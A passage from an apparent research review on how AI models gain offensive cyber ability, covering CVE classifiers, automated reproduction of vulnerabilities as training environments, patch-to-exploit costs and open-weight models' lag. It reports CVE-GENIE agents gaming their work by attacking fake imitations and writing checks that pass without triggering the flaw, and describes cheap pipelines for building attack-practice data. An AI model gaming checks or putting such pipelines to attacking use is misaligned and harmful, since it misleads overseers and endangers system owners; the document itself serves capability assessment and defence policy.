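Several other developers have trained small cybersecurity models, but most of these models don't write exploits. Their results are easy to misread, because a claim like "beats a model 15 times its size" can refer to a task of little use to an attacker.

Small specialized models get their best results in classification, where a model reads the description in a CVE record and names the type of mistake. *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification* (Mosievskiy, 2026) describes a model with only 125 million parameters, trained on 234,770 descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled the descriptions for about $395, and training took around four hours on one consumer graphics card. On an outside test, the model chose the right category 75.6% of the time, compared with 72.0% for GPT-4.

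But much of this task is recognising words. Mosievskiy also tried a simple statistical method that counts words and pairs of words. Neither this method nor the trained model takes the vulnerable program as input. On his own test set, which left out the more ambiguous cases, the simple method was right 84.9% of the time, compared with 87.4% for the trained model. The trained model's advantage was mainly on rare types of flaw.

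Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B has wider knowledge. Its developers trained a general model, Llama 3.1 8B, further on security text. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) reports a gain of just over three percentage points on questions about security threats, which brought the model roughly level with GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model. A later version, trained to reason before it answers, scored 75.3% on the outside classification test that Mosievskiy used. According to *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), gpt-oss scored 71.2% on that test but did slightly better than Cisco's reasoning model on multiple-choice questions about threats, with 71.4% against 69.1%.

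The reasoning version beat an ordinary Llama model of the same size by 22.2 points in classification but by only 8.3 points on the multiple-choice questions. Specialising may also limit a model's general knowledge. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), which covers a version trained to follow instructions, acknowledges that the model's score on a general-knowledge test is a possible sign of a narrow base of knowledge.

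Newer general models have reduced the advantage of this kind of training. *RedSage* (2026) introduces a security model built on the base version of Qwen3-8B, which averaged 80.81% on a set of security tests. Further training on security text added at most 3.75 points. Foundation-Sec-8B, an older specialist security model, averaged 76.90% on the same tests, which is lower than the Qwen3-8B base model scored before the further training.

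Detection is closer to what an attacker needs, because the model has to find a flaw in program code. VulnLLM-R does this by reasoning about what a program's data look like at each step. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) reports that VulnLLM-R outperforms both conventional analysis tools and general reasoning models. The paper lists a best score of 77.8% on the test set from VulnLLM-R's developers and 12.9% on PrimeVul, another detection test. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but the gap is a good reason not to trust a single detection score.

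A detector may also learn to recognise network programs instead of vulnerabilities if all its vulnerable examples come from network programs and all its safe examples come from calculators. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) tests for this problem with five models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned once on vulnerable code paired with its patched version and once on unpaired examples. The two versions in a pair are almost identical, so the model has to use the change that fixed the flaw, such as the length check added to Mantel, to tell them apart.

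Small models that carry out attacks are rarer. Hackphyr, which Rigaki, Catania and Garcia presented in 2024, is a 7-billion-parameter model that acts as an intruder in a simulated network. Its developers generated a training set for it and reported results comparable to GPT-4's. However, the simulation reduces an attack to a few abstract moves, such as scanning a network or exploiting a service, so the model doesn't have to write an exploit. Hackphyr shows that a small model can learn to plan within simple rules, which is useful, but breaking into a real server is much harder.

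In February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues described models with security knowledge as "mature and widely available" and agents trained to find zero-days as "underexplored". They argue that filtering dangerous data misses the main source of risk, because attacks often depend on general reasoning and programming. But they say that data on complex attacks is hard to obtain and that agents have not learned to use specialist tools well. Both claims can be true if general skill is enough for ordinary flaws but harder attacks require practice.

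### How much of the skill comes from domain text

Training on domain text helps most when the answer is a label or a fact that can be learned from similar descriptions. It also helps a weak model learn what an exploit should look like, which is probably a large part of what Qwen3-8B gained. It helped much less with writing exploits that target a particular flaw. Wallace and colleagues also found little sign that more specialised training fixes poor planning or poor tool use.

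These results are consistent with the premise that dangerous ability comes from domain data, because the models' original training almost certainly included many public exploits and write-ups. Qwen3-8B may have gained little from 4,500 more examples because it had already learned much of what such examples could teach it.

The experiments are stronger evidence against a narrower claim, that anyone can turn a small model into a capable attacker just by training it on the public archive. Chen and colleagues cleaned the data extensively and used a much larger model to improve the examples, but their small model still performed worse than a 30-billion-parameter model without that training. Downloading a better general model looks easier and more effective than collecting more exploits.

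The kind of data may matter more than the amount. Exploit-DB leaves out failed attempts, and Kimi generated its reasoning with access to the finished attack. gpt-oss was trained by trial and error, with a reward for real success, but on only 264 challenges. Training on many more attempts, automatically checked by running them, could still produce a much larger gain.

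## Turning public vulnerability records into practice environments

OpenAI had only 264 challenges to train gpt-oss on, and some researchers see a general shortage of such material. They argue that documents about attacks are plentiful, but that practice environments and verified trajectories (records of attempts that a machine has confirmed as successful) are scarce.

### The case that practice is scarce

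*Cyber-Zero*, by Zhuo and colleagues, compares security with ordinary programming. To train a model to fix bugs, a developer can take a program from GitHub along with the bug report and the fix, run the program, and record what the model does. After a security competition goes offline, someone has to get the vulnerable system running again before anyone can record a real attempt, with its wrong turns, even if the organisers have published the files.

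Most of the environments that existed in 2025 were designed to test models, not train them. The CTF-Dojo paper by Zhuo and colleagues lists 11 earlier collections of security tasks, the largest with 1,507 tasks, and none of them set any tasks aside for training. A developer could train on the test tasks, but the test would then be useless for measuring the result.

Real attacks are even harder to turn into training data. In the position paper on teaching AI agents to hack, Zhuo and colleagues point out that publishing the details of a complex attack on a real system raises ethical problems, and that labelling malware or vulnerabilities takes much more expertise than labelling photographs. Also, an environment produces training examples only if some model can succeed in it, and open models often can't.

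If this is right, the data-scarcity argument could still hold in cybersecurity. Governments and companies would guard environments and trajectories instead of documents. But that would work only if nobody could cheaply build the environments from public documents.

### From a one-sentence record to a working target

Mantel's CVE record says that long captions crash versions before 2.4. To turn that sentence into an environment, someone has to do four things:

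1. Find a copy of an affected version, such as 2.3.
2. Rebuild it with the libraries, settings and other programs it needs.
3. Make a picture that triggers the flaw.
4. Write a check that a machine can run, which is possible because a script can detect a frozen program or a deleted file.

CVE-GENIE, a system Ullah and colleagues described in September 2025, divides this work among several AI agents. One group collects the source code, the fix and any advisory. Others build the program, trigger the flaw and write the check. A separate agent, called a critic, reviews the work at each of these three stages.

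The critics are there because the agents took shortcuts. When an agent couldn't install a program, it sometimes wrote a simple imitation and attacked that. Some agents installed the newest version, which no longer had the flaw, or assumed that a server had started without confirming it. The checks could also be weak. One only searched the output for the name of an error, which a script could print without triggering the error. After the critic objected, the agent wrote a check that also verified the program's version and where in the code the error occurred.

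For other flaws, the check examines the result of the attack. For example, one web application let strangers delete other people's datasets. The script put a dataset into the application's database, ran the attack, and checked whether the dataset was gone.

The hardest part is getting the old program to run. In a preliminary trial on 60 flaws, the best combination of models set up 32 programs correctly, triggered the flaw in 16 of those, and wrote a valid check for 15 of the 16. Installation instructions were often wrong or incomplete, and CVE records don't contain any. Setting up old programs is ordinary system administration, so a model that gets better at general computer work should also get better at building environments for attacks.

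Ullah and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using 15 flaws that the full system reproduced reliably. Without the critics it reproduced eight, and without any feedback between agents it reproduced five. OpenAI's o3, working alone with the same tools, reproduced none. Limiting the full system to the prose description in the CVE record had a smaller effect. It still reproduced nine of the 15, though it took longer and cost more.

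### Half the records, for a few dollars each

In the main trial, CVE-GENIE tried to reproduce 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, making up to three attempts at each. It reproduced 428 of them, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE. No proof of concept was available for 231 of the 428. The CVEs were published after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers.

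People are not obviously better at this. Nguyen, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, note that the manual project on 368 Linux memory flaws, which took 3,600 hours of work, reported success on only 54.9% of them. The flaws were different, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the manual project took far more labor.

Ullah and colleagues do not make clear whether $2.77 is the average cost for all the CVEs they tried or only for the successes. In earlier tests a success cost about $2 and a failure up to $4, which is consistent with an average over both. If so, the whole trial cost about $2,300, or $5.44 for each environment it produced.

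We can use these figures for a rough estimate of what a full year of records might yield. Taking 48,185 as the number of CVEs published in 2025:

48,185 × 428/841 ≈ 24,500 environments

48,185 × $2.77 ≈ $133,000

If $2.77 is the cost per success, the total falls to about $68,000. Both totals are less than the $200,000 that WMDP cost to make.

The figure of 24,500 is an upper bound for a system like this one, because every flaw in the sample was in software with public source code. Many CVEs concern commercial programs, devices and other products whose code outsiders can't download and rebuild. If only a quarter of the year's records were suitable (an invented figure) and CVE-GENIE succeeded with half of those, it would produce about 6,000 environments for $33,000, which is still more than 20 times the number of challenges OpenAI used.

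The success rate may also rise. Of the 413 failures, 198 came from hitting the researchers' limits of 45 minutes or $5. Better models would finish more of these, and a larger budget might too.

Most of these environments would be modest targets, though. Ullah and colleagues count a flaw as reproduced once a script triggers it and a check confirms that it was triggered, so a crash can be enough. In their main example, overly complicated input causes a program that reads database queries to fail. A model could practise finding and triggering flaws in thousands of such programs without learning how to take control of a computer.

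### Cheaper results and easier samples

Two other projects reported higher success rates, on samples that excluded more of the difficult cases. In *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification*, Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino (2025) reproduced 71 of 102 CVEs, about 70%. They chose open-source software and left out some flaws their set-up could not handle, such as those requiring particular hardware. In several cases a person had to step in after the system used up its attempts.

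Nguyen and colleagues drew 110 flaws from CVE-GENIE's 841, using only those that affected Linux software and had a public proof of concept. A single agent worked on each flaw, and a second model judged the result. The agent reproduced 60 of the 110 (54.5%) at an average cost of $0.73 per attempt, or about $80 in total and $1.34 per success.

| Project | CVEs tried | Reproduced | Main restriction on the sample |
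|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-GENIE (Ullah and colleagues) | 841 | 428 (51%) | Public source code |
| Lotfi and colleagues | 102 | 71 (70%) | Hand-picked open-source software; some human help |
| NICE (Nguyen and colleagues) | 110 | 60 (54.5%) | Linux software with a public proof of concept |

NICE shows that building practice environments no longer requires an expensive model. Nguyen and colleagues used a cheap one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whereas Ullah and colleagues had found open models, including an earlier one from DeepSeek, unreliable at installing software. The newer model may have seen some of the flaws in training, since they were public by then. That would make the test a weaker measure of its skill, but the environments would be just as useful. NICE does not show that the success rate rose between 2025 and 2026, because its sample was easier.

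Nguyen and colleagues checked 12 of the successes by hand and found no false ones. Even if 10% of the successes were false, a sample that small would contain no false ones more than a quarter of the time. They also found that a few tests passed in some runs and failed in others. In training, such tests would sometimes penalize a model for a correct attack.

NICE also addresses the complaint that environments disappear. It stores each one as a short text recipe that lists exact software versions, drawing on an archive of Linux packages that goes back to 2003. Anyone with the recipe can rebuild the same virtual machines years later with a single command. The public collection holds 56 recipes, mostly for flaws disclosed since 2014. There are far more CVE records than that, but a recipe is as easy to share as the record it came from.

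### Where the agents fail

The most discouraging evidence concerns web software. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* evaluated 20 agents. The best three could reproduce vulnerabilities in simple libraries (code that other programs use) but failed on services with several components. Their performance fell by more than a third when the researchers gave them incomplete login information.

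The agents would have failed on Mantel for the same reason if the picture frame had needed an online account, a photo server and a database. An agent might have made the right picture but been unable to log in to deliver it.

The web study and CVE-GENIE largely agree on where the difficulty lies, though their results seem to contradict each other. CVE-GENIE reproduced 73% of the flaws in libraries and 45% of those in web applications. It failed on every flaw in Discourse, which is forum software, because the installation guide was on an outside website that the agents couldn't open. CVE-GENIE also used critics and specialised agents, while the web study tested existing agents, two of them made for software engineering and one for security work. o3 alone reproduced none of Ullah and colleagues' 15 easy flaws, so it isn't surprising that agents not designed to reproduce CVEs did badly.

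The web study shows that the difficult environments can be built. Its researchers set up all 80 by hand, although they had made the job easier by leaving out projects larger than 30 megabytes. The agents lacked a way to do the same with little effort.

Automatically built environments are not representative of the software that intruders encounter. CVE-GENIE reproduced only six of 34 flaws in desktop programs, partly because its agents could type commands but not click on anything. A model trained on its output would get much more practice with libraries than with the logins and connected services that protect a company's data.

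### Writing the practice sessions without a computer

To train a model by example, a developer needs good trajectories as well as an environment. Cyber-Zero produces such trajectories without running any vulnerable software.

Zhuo and colleagues collected 6,188 write-ups of CTF challenges from 543 competitions. For each one, two copies of a DeepSeek model simulated an attempt. One played the contestant and saw only the challenge. The other played the computer and invented a plausible response to every command. It could also see the write-up and the hidden string, and it gave small hints when the contestant got stuck. The researchers kept an attempt only if the contestant found the right string, the format was correct, and a language model also found the attempt consistent with the write-up.

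The method restored some of the dead ends that write-ups leave out, but these were imaginary, and nobody could confirm that a real computer would have responded the same way. The method also depended on the hints, since the contestant rarely succeeded without them.

The researchers fine-tuned several open-weight models on 9,464 of these simulated trajectories, then tested them on 323 real challenges. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, solved 22.0% of the challenges before fine-tuning and 33.4% after. The number it solved rose from 60 to 75 of the 91 high-school-level challenges, from 9 to 26 of the 192 at university level, and from 2 to 7 of the 40 at professional level.

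Some of this improvement probably came from learning how to use the test's tools. One of the other models, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to fix software bugs, scored zero on the high-school challenges before the new training and 46.2% after it. A general model of the same size scored 34.1% with no security training, so the zero looks more like a problem with the format than a lack of knowledge.

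### Practising on live challenges

CTF-Dojo, from the same research group, uses real software. Its challenges come from an archive of old competitions kept by pwn.college, a teaching project at Arizona State University. A language model writes the files needed to run each challenge, and a script then builds the environment and tests whether it starts and responds. This worked for 650 of 658 challenges in all three trial runs. The process took an average of half a second per challenge, while an expert could need up to an hour.

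These challenges were easier to rebuild than most CVEs because the archive already had the right files and brief instructions. The automatic test shows only that a challenge starts, and the researchers tried just a tenth of the challenges by hand.

They then had two open models attempt the challenges, with help from matching public write-ups when these could be found. The researchers removed the write-ups from the saved trajectories so that the student model would not learn to rely on them. They also changed details such as file locations between attempts. With these changes, one of the models solved 211 challenges within four attempts at each, compared with 169 without them.

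The final training set had only 486 trajectories. The table gives the percentage of the 323 test challenges that each model solved.

| Model | Before training | After Cyber-Zero (9,464 simulated trajectories) | After CTF-Dojo (486 verified trajectories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 23.2 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1 | 29.1 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.0 | 33.4 | 31.9 |

CTF-Dojo gave the largest model most of the benefit of the simulated data with about a twentieth as much data. Zhuo and colleagues take this as evidence for the value of verified practice. They may be right, but the two training sets also differed in their challenges and in the models that produced the trajectories, and the smaller Qwen models did clearly better with the simulated data. A cleaner comparison would train the same model on 486 trajectories of each kind.

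The results count against the claim that environments are the scarce input. If imaginary practice sessions work about as well as real ones, a developer can do without environments, at least for competition challenges. Even if real sessions are much better, CTF-Dojo shows that a developer can get hundreds of environments from a public archive.

Both methods also produced models that outperformed a model that supplied their training examples. The DeepSeek model that wrote the Cyber-Zero trajectories, and some of those for CTF-Dojo, scored 30.3% on the test challenges, slightly less than either trained version of Qwen3-32B. The trained models could surpass it because it used published write-ups while generating the examples, which it could not have produced as easily alone.

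The two models solved only 274 of CTF-Dojo's 658 challenges, even with several attempts and some write-ups. The other 384 environments worked but produced no examples. The developers had more environments than they could use because they lacked a model good enough to solve the harder ones.

These gains are larger than OpenAI's near-zero result with gpt-oss, probably because the Qwen models had more basic skills left to learn. The largest Qwen model's scores were still rising steadily when CTF-Dojo's trajectories ran out, so it's unclear how much more the method could raise them. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) reports that a seven-person team raised the CyberGym success rates of three open-weight models by an average of 23.76% with environments built largely from public vulnerability records. This result is self-reported.

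### Should anyone build this for defence?

Zhuo and colleagues argue in a position paper that defenders should deliberately train attacking agents. An attacker who can try thousands of targets cheaply will profit even if most attempts fail, and defenders who only block known attacks won't anticipate new ones. The researchers don't expect data filtering to prevent such attacks, so they would rather have defenders find them first.

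They propose keeping the attacking agents inside cyber ranges that have no connection to the internet and log everything an agent does. Developers would test each version of an agent and restrict it according to its ability. Only patches, tests and separate defensive models trained on the results would leave the range. For Mantel, the attacking agent would find the missing length check, and the company would receive a fix and a test to catch the mistake if it came back.

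The same environments and trajectories can also train an agent for a criminal, as the researchers largely concede. The position paper says that keeping such skills in responsible hands is even harder than creating them. In the CTF-Dojo paper, Zhuo and colleagues promise to release their code, even though they say their approach lowers the technical barrier to training powerful agents and expect advanced cyber capabilities to spread widely and soon.

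Ullah and colleagues have released CVE-GENIE, its environments and the complete logs of its runs, partly so that others can fine-tune open models on them. They included only flaws with public patches. Mantel's flaw would still work on every frame whose owner has not updated, so this restriction does not prevent attacks on real systems, although they say it does. Their better argument for the release is that defenders need working examples to test their tools, and that attackers could build their own anyway.

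The position paper's safeguards work poorly when environments are public. Restricting access to an attacking agent achieves little if anyone can download the environments and train another. Withholding new environments would achieve little more, since Nguyen and colleagues could rebuild one for about a dollar. It might even hurt defenders more, because they can use an environment to test a patch without training any model to attack.

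Access controls are more likely to work for practice data that can't be derived from public records. According to the position paper, current benchmarks leave out important stages of an attack, such as combining several exploits and controlling a machine after the break-in. To practise those stages, a model would need a realistic copy of a whole organisation's network, with accounts, logs and defenders who react. Companies and governments that build such copies could reasonably keep them private, because an outsider could not recreate them from a list of CVEs.

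## Tests that change the information given or the model used

Attackers can use public vulnerability records without training a model on them, by pasting a record or a patch into the prompt. Several teams have measured how much this helps by giving the same model the same task with different amounts of information. Other teams have kept the information fixed and changed the model, which gives a rough idea of how much the results depend on general ability.

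### With and without a description

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test on 15 n-days, mostly in web software, each reproduced in a sealed environment. OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%) when it had the CVE description and only one (7%) when it didn't. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited none, even with the description.

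The 87% figure counts a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts succeeded. A single attempt succeeded only 40% of the time. The agent could also search the web, so the description may have led it to other public material, possibly including exploits. Without the description, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five cases, a third of the total, but it exploited only one of them. The description therefore seems to have helped GPT-4 write the exploit as well as find the flaw.

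Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, built this kind of comparison into their benchmark, which covers 1,507 flaws in 188 open-source projects. It has four levels of information:

- Level 0 provides only the source code of the vulnerable program.
- Level 1 adds a short description of the flaw, typically about 24 words.
- Level 2 adds a record of which parts of the code were running when an earlier input crashed the program.
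- Level 3 adds the patch and the patched source code.

For Mantel, level 1 would add a sentence about long captions, and level 3 would show the new length check. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, triggered the right flaw in 3.5% of tasks at level 0 and about 9.4% at level 1. Wang and colleagues report that the crash record and the patch raised its success rate much further. Newer models score higher, but the levels will probably rank in the same order.

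The level 0 score understates the danger because an input counts only if it doesn't crash the patched program. An agent that found a different flaw would crash both versions and score nothing, although an intruder could use either flaw. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search 431 open-source projects for any flaw. They confirmed 25 previously unreported flaws, so even 2025 models could find some without a public record to guide them.

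Hints still help more recent models. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 110 flaws in 15 web applications. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 16.1% of the flaws on average when given only an application's address, and 33.0% when also told which pages were vulnerable and to what kind of attack. Without hints, it often failed to reach the vulnerable page. It found 35% of flaws two steps from the starting page but only 11% of those six steps away.

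Liu and colleagues also built eight simulated company networks. Giving GPT-5.5 a map of the network and details of its known weaknesses raised its success rate from 31.7% to 46.3%, but it still failed more than half the time. Knowing about a weakness doesn't help much if the model can't reach the machine that has it. In one network, agents broke into the company's wiki but didn't search it properly for the passwords they needed to go further.

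Small models can benefit even more. In *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, Probst, Happe and Cito (2026) set up 12 Linux systems, each with one deliberate mistake that let an ordinary user become the administrator. Their hints gave only a general idea of where the mistake might be. With an improved harness but no hint, Llama 3.1 8B solved two of the 12 cases in at least one of three attempts. With a hint, it solved eight.

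| Test | Model | Less information | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4 | No description: 7% | CVE description: 87% |
| CyberGym | GPT-4.1 | Source code: 3.5% | Source code and description: 9.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, web applications | GPT-5.5 | Address: 16.1% | Vulnerable pages and types of flaw: 33.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, company networks | GPT-5.5 | Entry point: 31.7% | Network map and known weaknesses: 46.3% |
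| Probst and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, improved harness | No hint: 17% | Vague hint: 67% |

The rows aren't comparable because the tasks and scoring differ. But every model did better with more information, and sometimes a single sentence was enough to help. Filtering the training data can't prevent this because the user supplies the information after training, as with the abstracts in *Deep Ignorance*.

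### From a patch to an exploit

Vulnerability descriptions and patches have to be public because owners of affected systems need to know what to update. A cautious researcher can still withhold the exploit, but that protects people only if it is hard to make an exploit from the patch.

Anyday Security's *"No Public PoC" Is Dead* (2026) claims that it is now cheap to build an exploit for a patched flaw when none is public. In November the company described a test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, on hundreds of patched flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers and in the kernels, or core programs, of Windows and Linux. The model got the public advisory and the patch but no exploit. It produced at least a reproducible crash for more than 200 flaws and built working exploits for some of them. Anyday Security could find no public exploit for 80% of the flaws the model exploited. The median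 cost was $25.42.

These results come from Anyday Security's account of its own product. The company offers the exploits to verified defenders through a service called ExploitTotal, so it benefits if people believe the threat is new and serious. It doesn't say how many flaws it tried or how many working exploits it got, so the 80% could be eight out of ten or 160 out of 200. It also doesn't say whether the median cost includes failed attempts. In its most detailed example, GLM-5.3 triggered a flaw in Linux's networking code and the company's "pipeline" then gained administrator rights, for $48.65. It isn't clear how much of this the model did and how much depended on the software around it.

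The 80% is also less surprising than it sounds. Only about 4% of CVE records get a public exploit within a year, so about 96% of a random sample of recent flaws would have none. Anyday Security doesn't report how often the model succeeded without a public exploit, which is the figure that matters.

Independent results support part of the claim. CVE-GENIE also reproduced many flaws without a public proof of concept, though a crash could count as success. British and American government testers got much weaker results with GLM-5.2, the version before the GLM-5.3 model that Anyday Security used, on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, GLM-5.2 produced no full exploits. The difference may be because GLM-5.3 is much better, Anyday Security has a better harness, or most of its working exploits are for easier flaws.

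The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, compared the code of React, a popular tool for building websites, before and after several security patches. With a language model's help, he had a working exploit in half an hour. Such work used to take experienced people days. This is Anand's own account. Because he has more than ten years of experience, it is better evidence that AI speeds up experts than that it replaces them.

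Sometimes an agent doesn't need the patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, an open-source developer who learned that his agents could find an exploit from a rumour about a flaw, "just by knowing roughly what it was about". He could have used the exploit well before the public patch. He had no comparison run without the rumour, so the agents might have found the flaw anyway, and as an experienced developer he probably knew where to point them. But his account is plausible given how much a vague hint helped in Probst and colleagues' tests. Willison, whom Schneier also quotes, thinks open-source projects need an alternative to embargoes (agreements between developers to keep a flaw secret until a patch is ready).

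If Mantel is open source, anyone can compare versions 2.3 and 2.4, see the new length check, and guess that a long caption will crash the older version. Ana can refuse to publish her picture, but somebody with a good model can probably make another for a few dollars. Even if Anyday Security's figure is ten times too low, the corrected figure of about $250 would not deter a serious criminal. The company could release the patch without explaining it, but anyone could still read the changed lines.

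Withholding exploit code therefore delays attackers less than it used to. It still stops people who can only run a finished exploit, and it may slow down an attacker when the flaw is hard to exploit. It also protects closed-source software such as Windows better than open-source software. Anyday Security included Windows flaws in its test but doesn't report separate results for them.

A public exploit isn't always useful. In one of Liu and colleagues' networks, GPT-5.5 first tried to break into a server with Metasploit and failed. On another attempt at the same server, it wrote its own exploit, which worked.

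### Small models that understand the flaw but can't trigger it

In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues kept the information the same and changed the model. They tested 12 configurations of Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen models, with 4 to 35 billion parameters, on a single graphics card. Some configurations were lower-precision versions of the same model, which are smaller and usually faster. Each configuration tried ten CyberGym tasks three times, with the source code and a description of the flaw.

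The models succeeded in 211 of the 360 runs. The table shows some of the configurations.

| Model | Successes in 30 runs | Successes in the 12 runs on the hardest four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion parameters | 14 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 18 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | 21 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 21 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion, lower precision | 21 | 8 |

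These tasks require only a crash, whereas Fang and colleagues required a real exploit, so the smallest model's 14 successes are not directly comparable with the results of the eight open-weight models that exploited nothing in 2024. Two of the ten tasks also accept almost any input, including an empty file, which could account for up to six of the 14 successes. No model with fewer than 27 billion parameters succeeded on any of the four hardest tasks.

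Good results don't require expensive hardware. The full-precision 27-billion-parameter models take up 54 gigabytes each, but a compressed version of Qwen3.5 takes up only 14 and succeeded in 19 of 30 runs. The lower-precision version of Qwen3.8 may have done better than the full-precision version on the hardest tasks partly because it was faster. Seven of the full-precision version's 12 runs on those tasks hit the two-hour limit.

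García-Carrasco and colleagues then read records of individual runs. In almost every run they examined, including the failures, the model named the vulnerable function and explained the flaw correctly. Runs failed because the model couldn't turn the explanation into a working input.

One task involved a program that reads images. An image file normally starts with a few bytes that identify its format, but in many runs the model used the first byte of a related format instead. The program rejected those files before reaching the vulnerable code. In 13 of the 36 runs on this task, the model never submitted a file with the right opening bytes, and all 13 failed. In one of these, it submitted 243 different files with the same wrong byte. In another run, the model checked its file after 27 failures, noticed the mistake, and crashed the program on the next attempt.

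A model attacking Mantel could fail in the same way. It could understand that a long caption freezes the frame but keep sending files that the frame doesn't recognise as pictures.

The correct explanations came from models that had been given a description of the flaw. For the image program, according to Wang and colleagues, this description included the vulnerable function's name and the condition that triggers the flaw. The test therefore shows that small models can follow a good description, but not that they could find the flaw without one.

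Probst and colleagues tested models without hints and concluded that finding the flaw was the main obstacle. This doesn't contradict García-Carrasco and colleagues, because a model given a description can skip that step and go straight to the input. Probst and colleagues also tested older models.

The right opening byte and the habit of checking one's own work, both missing in the image task, aren't specific to hacking. Removing exploits from the training data probably wouldn't make a model worse at either. Training it on more exploits might not make it much better, which fits the small gains from fine-tuning on Exploit-DB.

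Probst and colleagues added techniques to the harness one at a time. With a hint but no added techniques, Llama 3.1 8B solved two of the 12 cases. When the harness also made it analyse the result of each command before choosing the next, it solved six. Adding step-by-step reasoning raised the total to seven, and adding passages from two public guides to attack techniques raised it to eight. A difference of one case could easily be chance, but the jump from two to six is less likely to be.

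WhiteRabbitNeo, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on cybersecurity, solved five cases when given a hint and all the techniques, compared with eight each for two general models of about the same size. The comparison isn't quite fair because WhiteRabbitNeo often timed out, but it gives no sign that the specialized model had an advantage. Domain knowledge did matter somewhat, since some of the small models didn't know particular attack techniques even when asked directly. The harness could supply part of that knowledge from public guides, without any training.

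### How far open-weight models trail

The best open-weight models are much larger than the ones García-Carrasco and colleagues tested. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares them with closed models. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short security tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. On AISI's simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

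The main network, called The Last Ones, represents a company with about 20 machines. An attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the comparison, did worse here than the headline suggests. It fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and wasn't the best closed model of its time. But a long attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost an estimated $1.19, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5.

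A lag in months is easier to interpret with a rate of progress. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports an AISI estimate from February 2026. The length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take, had doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, the best closed models can handle tasks longer than the open-weight models can by a factor between

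2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8 and 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8

If an open-weight model could reliably do one-hour tasks, the best closed model could do tasks that take roughly two to three hours. This is only a rough guide because progress is uneven. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded earlier projections in April 2026, and AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jump.

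Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, was an early test of this. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published its weights. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the model and reported that it was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

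| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Full exploits for 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The exploit test also gives credit for earlier stages, such as triggering a crash or gaining some control over the program's memory. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall by completing some of these stages, but it never got as far as running its own code. An open-weight model can therefore look only a few months behind on crashes and short tasks and still be unable to write the most valuable exploits.

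UK AISI / CAISI switched off the closed models' safeguards for these tests, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

The one complete attack in ten attempts may matter more than the average, because an attacker who can try many times needs only one success if failures have no consequences. That condition holds in The Last Ones because nobody is defending the network. The model also starts with access to the network, and the test's designers made sure that a route to the end existed. UK AISI / CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it that initial access.

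Closed models have improved quickly on the same network, The Last Ones. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts, and that no model tested by then had completed Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system. The best closed models in the later comparison completed The Last Ones in six or seven attempts.

These open-weight models aren't narrow specialists. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*), about 100 times as many as the 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Anyone can download it, but few people own the hardware to run it. The lag is probably longer for a model that fits on one graphics card, though nobody has measured that on AISI's tests.

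### Is hacking a by-product of general ability?

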